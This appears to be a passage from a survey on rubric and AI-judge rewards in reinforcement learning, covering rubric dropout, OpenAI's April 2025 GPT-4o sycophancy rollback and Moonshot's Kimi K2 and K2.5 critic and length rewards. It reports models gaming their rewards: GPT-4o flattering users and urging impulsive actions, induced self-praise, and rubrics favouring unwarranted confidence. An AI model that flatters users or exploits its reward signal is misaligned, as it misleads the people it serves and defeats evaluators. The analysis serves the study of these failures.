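Dropout doesn't write new criteria, and better criteria might help more than dropout does. But a judge that gives full credit for half of a compound criterion will probably do the same with the next one. Judges differ greatly in how often they give credit wrongly. Measured against Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, GPT-OSS-120B did so on about 5% of medical criteria and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 37%. EvoLM and RACE, which rely on a small frozen judge, could be exposed to such errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts,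 which is useful alongside these methods but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

### Comparing rewards after a revision

Rewards under a rubric and its replacement aren't directly comparable, because the average can fall when the criteria become harder or rise when they become easier, without any change in the policy. GRPO can still use these rewards as long as all the responses to a prompt face the same criteria, since it compares rewards only within a group. Rubric Dropout therefore makes one random selection of criteria for the whole group. If each response had its own selection, two identical responses that meet one criterion and miss another could score 1 and 0.

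The training curve is still hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues solve this by recording the score on the full rubric at every step, though only part of it counts as reward. When the criteria themselves change, a developer can do the same with a saved copy of the original rubric or, as SkillRubric does, score one set of responses under both versions. The stopping signal from Mahmoud and colleagues also needs a fixed rubric, because changing the rubric in the policy's instructions changes the gap even if the policy stays the same.

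## Reports from deployed systems

The failures in those studies happened in experiments, mostly with models of eight billion parameters or fewer. Developers train the models they release at a much larger scale and with many rewards at once. Their published accounts can show that they used a method or that a failure reached users, but rarely establish the cause, because a new version usually changes several things and the developer decides what to publish.

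### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in the people who evaluate it, so its responses look better without being better. Sycophancy can therefore be a form of overoptimization, with human approval as the proxy reward.

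OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, but it probably trained a model to predict them, since users can't rate the responses that a policy writes during training. Because the judgments came from users rather than an AI judge, the case is evidence about how developers evaluate a trained model, not about AI feedback.

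OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't say what that signal was, but notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Changes that look safe separately can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores a flattering response 0.3 lower than a plain one, and that each of two changes raises the flattering response's score by 0.2. With either change alone, the flattering response still scores 0.1 lower and training discourages it, but with both it scores 0.1 higher and training encourages it. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also tested the combined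 model, but none of those tests measured sycophancy.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
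| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

The A/B test wasn't independent of the reward, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A policy that had learned to please the people who give these ratings would do well on both. Several of the rubric experiments have the same weakness, since they use the same judge for training and final grading.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem, but they didn't identify it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made this work part of its release process. It had to decide whether to release the update when test results were good but a few people felt vaguely uneasy. It released the update because users had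 responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI doesn't say how often expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from this case how reliable their impressions are, or whether they should be able to veto a release.

After release, the problem became clear within two days. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised several changes to its process:

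- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

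Most of these changes concern evaluation rather than the reward, which makes sense because OpenAI hadn't established which training change caused the problem. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. It doesn't report running the obvious test, which would be to train the same update without the rating signal.

### Kimi K2's self-critique

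Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did learn from AI feedback. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot used automatic checks as rewards where it could, for example in mathematics and coding. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judged its own responses, a method Moonshot calls a self-critique rubric reward.

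Moonshot first trained K2 to act as a judge, which it calls the critic, on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt. The critic then ranks them by comparing them in pairs using a combination of rubrics.

| Kind of rubric | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Core | Clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without unwarranted flattery |
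| Prescriptive | No compliments to the user at the start, and no sentences about why the response is good |
| Human-annotated | Requirements that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction |

The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, such as the self-praise that Wang and colleagues induced with a planted flaw. The rule against opening compliments would catch the most obvious sycophancy, but not a response that politely agrees with a bad plan. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but the critic can also weigh the rubrics against its own assessment of quality, so the written criteria don't fully determine the ranking.

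Comparing responses in pairs also helps avoid saturation. In its description of the method, Moonshot doesn't explain how the ranking becomes a numerical reward, but suppose the reward is the share of comparisons a response wins. If the critic ranks four responses without ties, they get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether they are all poor or all excellent. The policy can therefore keep learning after its responses meet every criterion. The drawback is oversensitivity, since four equally good responses also get these rewards unless the critic can call a tie.

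### Updating the critic during training

Moonshot continued to train the critic during reinforcement learning, using K2's current responses to prompts with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check can show which responses succeeded. Learning to recognize good responses on these tasks is meant to help the critic judge other tasks too. Because the responses come from the current policy, the critic's standards should also keep up as the policy improves.

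Moonshot updates the judge but doesn't describe changing the wording of the rubrics during training. EvoLM and RACE change the wording of the rubrics and keep the judge fixed.

Training the critic on K2's own responses is sensible, given what Razin and colleagues found about proxies trained on the policy's responses. But Moonshot's method also relies on the critic transferring what it learns from verifiable tasks to other tasks. Such transfer is plausible for the reasoning in a long answer, but less so for humor or tact, since mathematics problems provide little evidence about either.

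The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* doesn't isolate the effect of updating the critic, because its evaluation compares the finished K2 with other models and not with a version of K2 trained with a frozen critic. It credits the whole framework with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want.

On July 17, 2025, Moonshot's K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, with more than 3,000 votes. In Moonshot's own tests on Chinese prompts, K2 won 65% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and lost 17%. Because these results reflect everything Moonshot did to build K2, including pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, they don't show whether the critic's contribution was large or negligible.

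Moonshot also acknowledges that its rubrics may favor confident responses, even to ambiguous or subjective questions. It says the rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the criteria reward a single clear recommendation. Neither of the two published prescriptive rules mentions hedging, so either the published list is incomplete or the critic applies the rules broadly.

Updating the critic probably doesn't fix this problem. A correct final answer to a mathematics problem passes the check with or without a caveat, so the check can't teach the critic when a caveat is useful. Moonshot reports several tests of K2's factual accuracy, but its main results don't include a test of whether K2 sounds confident only when it's likely to be right.

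### Rewards in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot has since released K2.5 and the larger *Kimi K3* (2026). The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a wider use of AI feedback, in which language models judge conversation and also the work of agents that write code, search for information or produce artifacts such as documents. For these agents, Moonshot adds the judges' scores to rewards from automatic checks. A check might show that a program works, while a judge scores how closely the response followed the instructions and whether it gave the right amount of detail.

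Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different kinds of task, so that the policy doesn't learn to exploit a single one. Rubric Dropout has a similar aim. In its description of its reinforcement learning, Moonshot doesn't compare this approach with using a single rubric or say whether the judges or rubrics changed during training.

The training algorithms for K2 and K2.5 don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the gaps between the judges' scores matters more than in GRPO. This setup is closer to the setting of the variance theorem than most of the rubric experiments are, and it gives Moonshot a practical reason to want judges that make fine distinctions.

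The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* does describe one criterion that changes in response to the policy, although it concerns the length of responses and doesn't need an AI judge. The method, called Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one phase, the reward is the ordinary reward r. In the other, it is

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) if r̄(x) < λ or |y| ≤ budget(x), and 0 otherwise

Here r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses to the problem, λ is a threshold, and |y| is the length of the response in tokens. Moonshot sets each problem's budget at the start of training, based on the lengths of the policy's correct responses. The budget then stays the same, but it applies only once the policy can usually solve the problem.

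Suppose λ is 0.8, the budget is 2,000 tokens and the policy writes eight responses. If four are correct, the average reward is 0.5, which is below λ, so length doesn't matter. If all eight are correct but three are longer than 2,000 tokens, those three get 0 and the others get 1. Without the length limit, all eight would get 1 and every advantage would be zero, which is called advantage collapse. RARE replaces saturated criteria to avoid the same problem.

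Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and reports that it shortened responses by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened responses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests of broader knowledge, with a marginal loss of accuracy. The evidence for Toggle is better than the evidence Moonshot gives for updating the critic, because it measures the effect of one method on one model. Moonshot also says that models trained under rigid budgets often failed to benefit from longer reasoning later, but it gives no scores for a model trained with the limit always on, so the results don't show how much switching the limit on and off matters.

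### How developers choose a reward

K2 is its own critic, so Moonshot didn't need to choose one from existing reward models. This avoids the harmful mismatch between reward model and policy that Malik and colleagues found. But when judging, a model may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing, as the JudgeBench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest. Verifiable tasks can correct some of these errors, but only the kinds that an automatic check can detect.

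OpenAI describes something closer to choosing rewards by trial training. The company says it is always experimenting with new reward signals and evaluating the resulting models. Before a release, it also runs an A/B test and hands-on testing. This approach measures the trained policy directly, so it doesn't depend on whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts policy quality. But the tests have to cover the right qualities, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no test for the one that got worse. In this account, OpenAI doesn't say what results a new signal needs before the company adopts it, or how it sets the signal's weight.

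Neither company mentions reward benchmarks in describing its rewards. Both may still use benchmarks, for example to rule out weak reward models before an expensive training run. Reward models that scored well but did badly in a trial run would be the most useful cases for judging these benchmarks. Developers have little reason to publish such cases, because they can discard the reward before any user notices. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update only after the problem became public.
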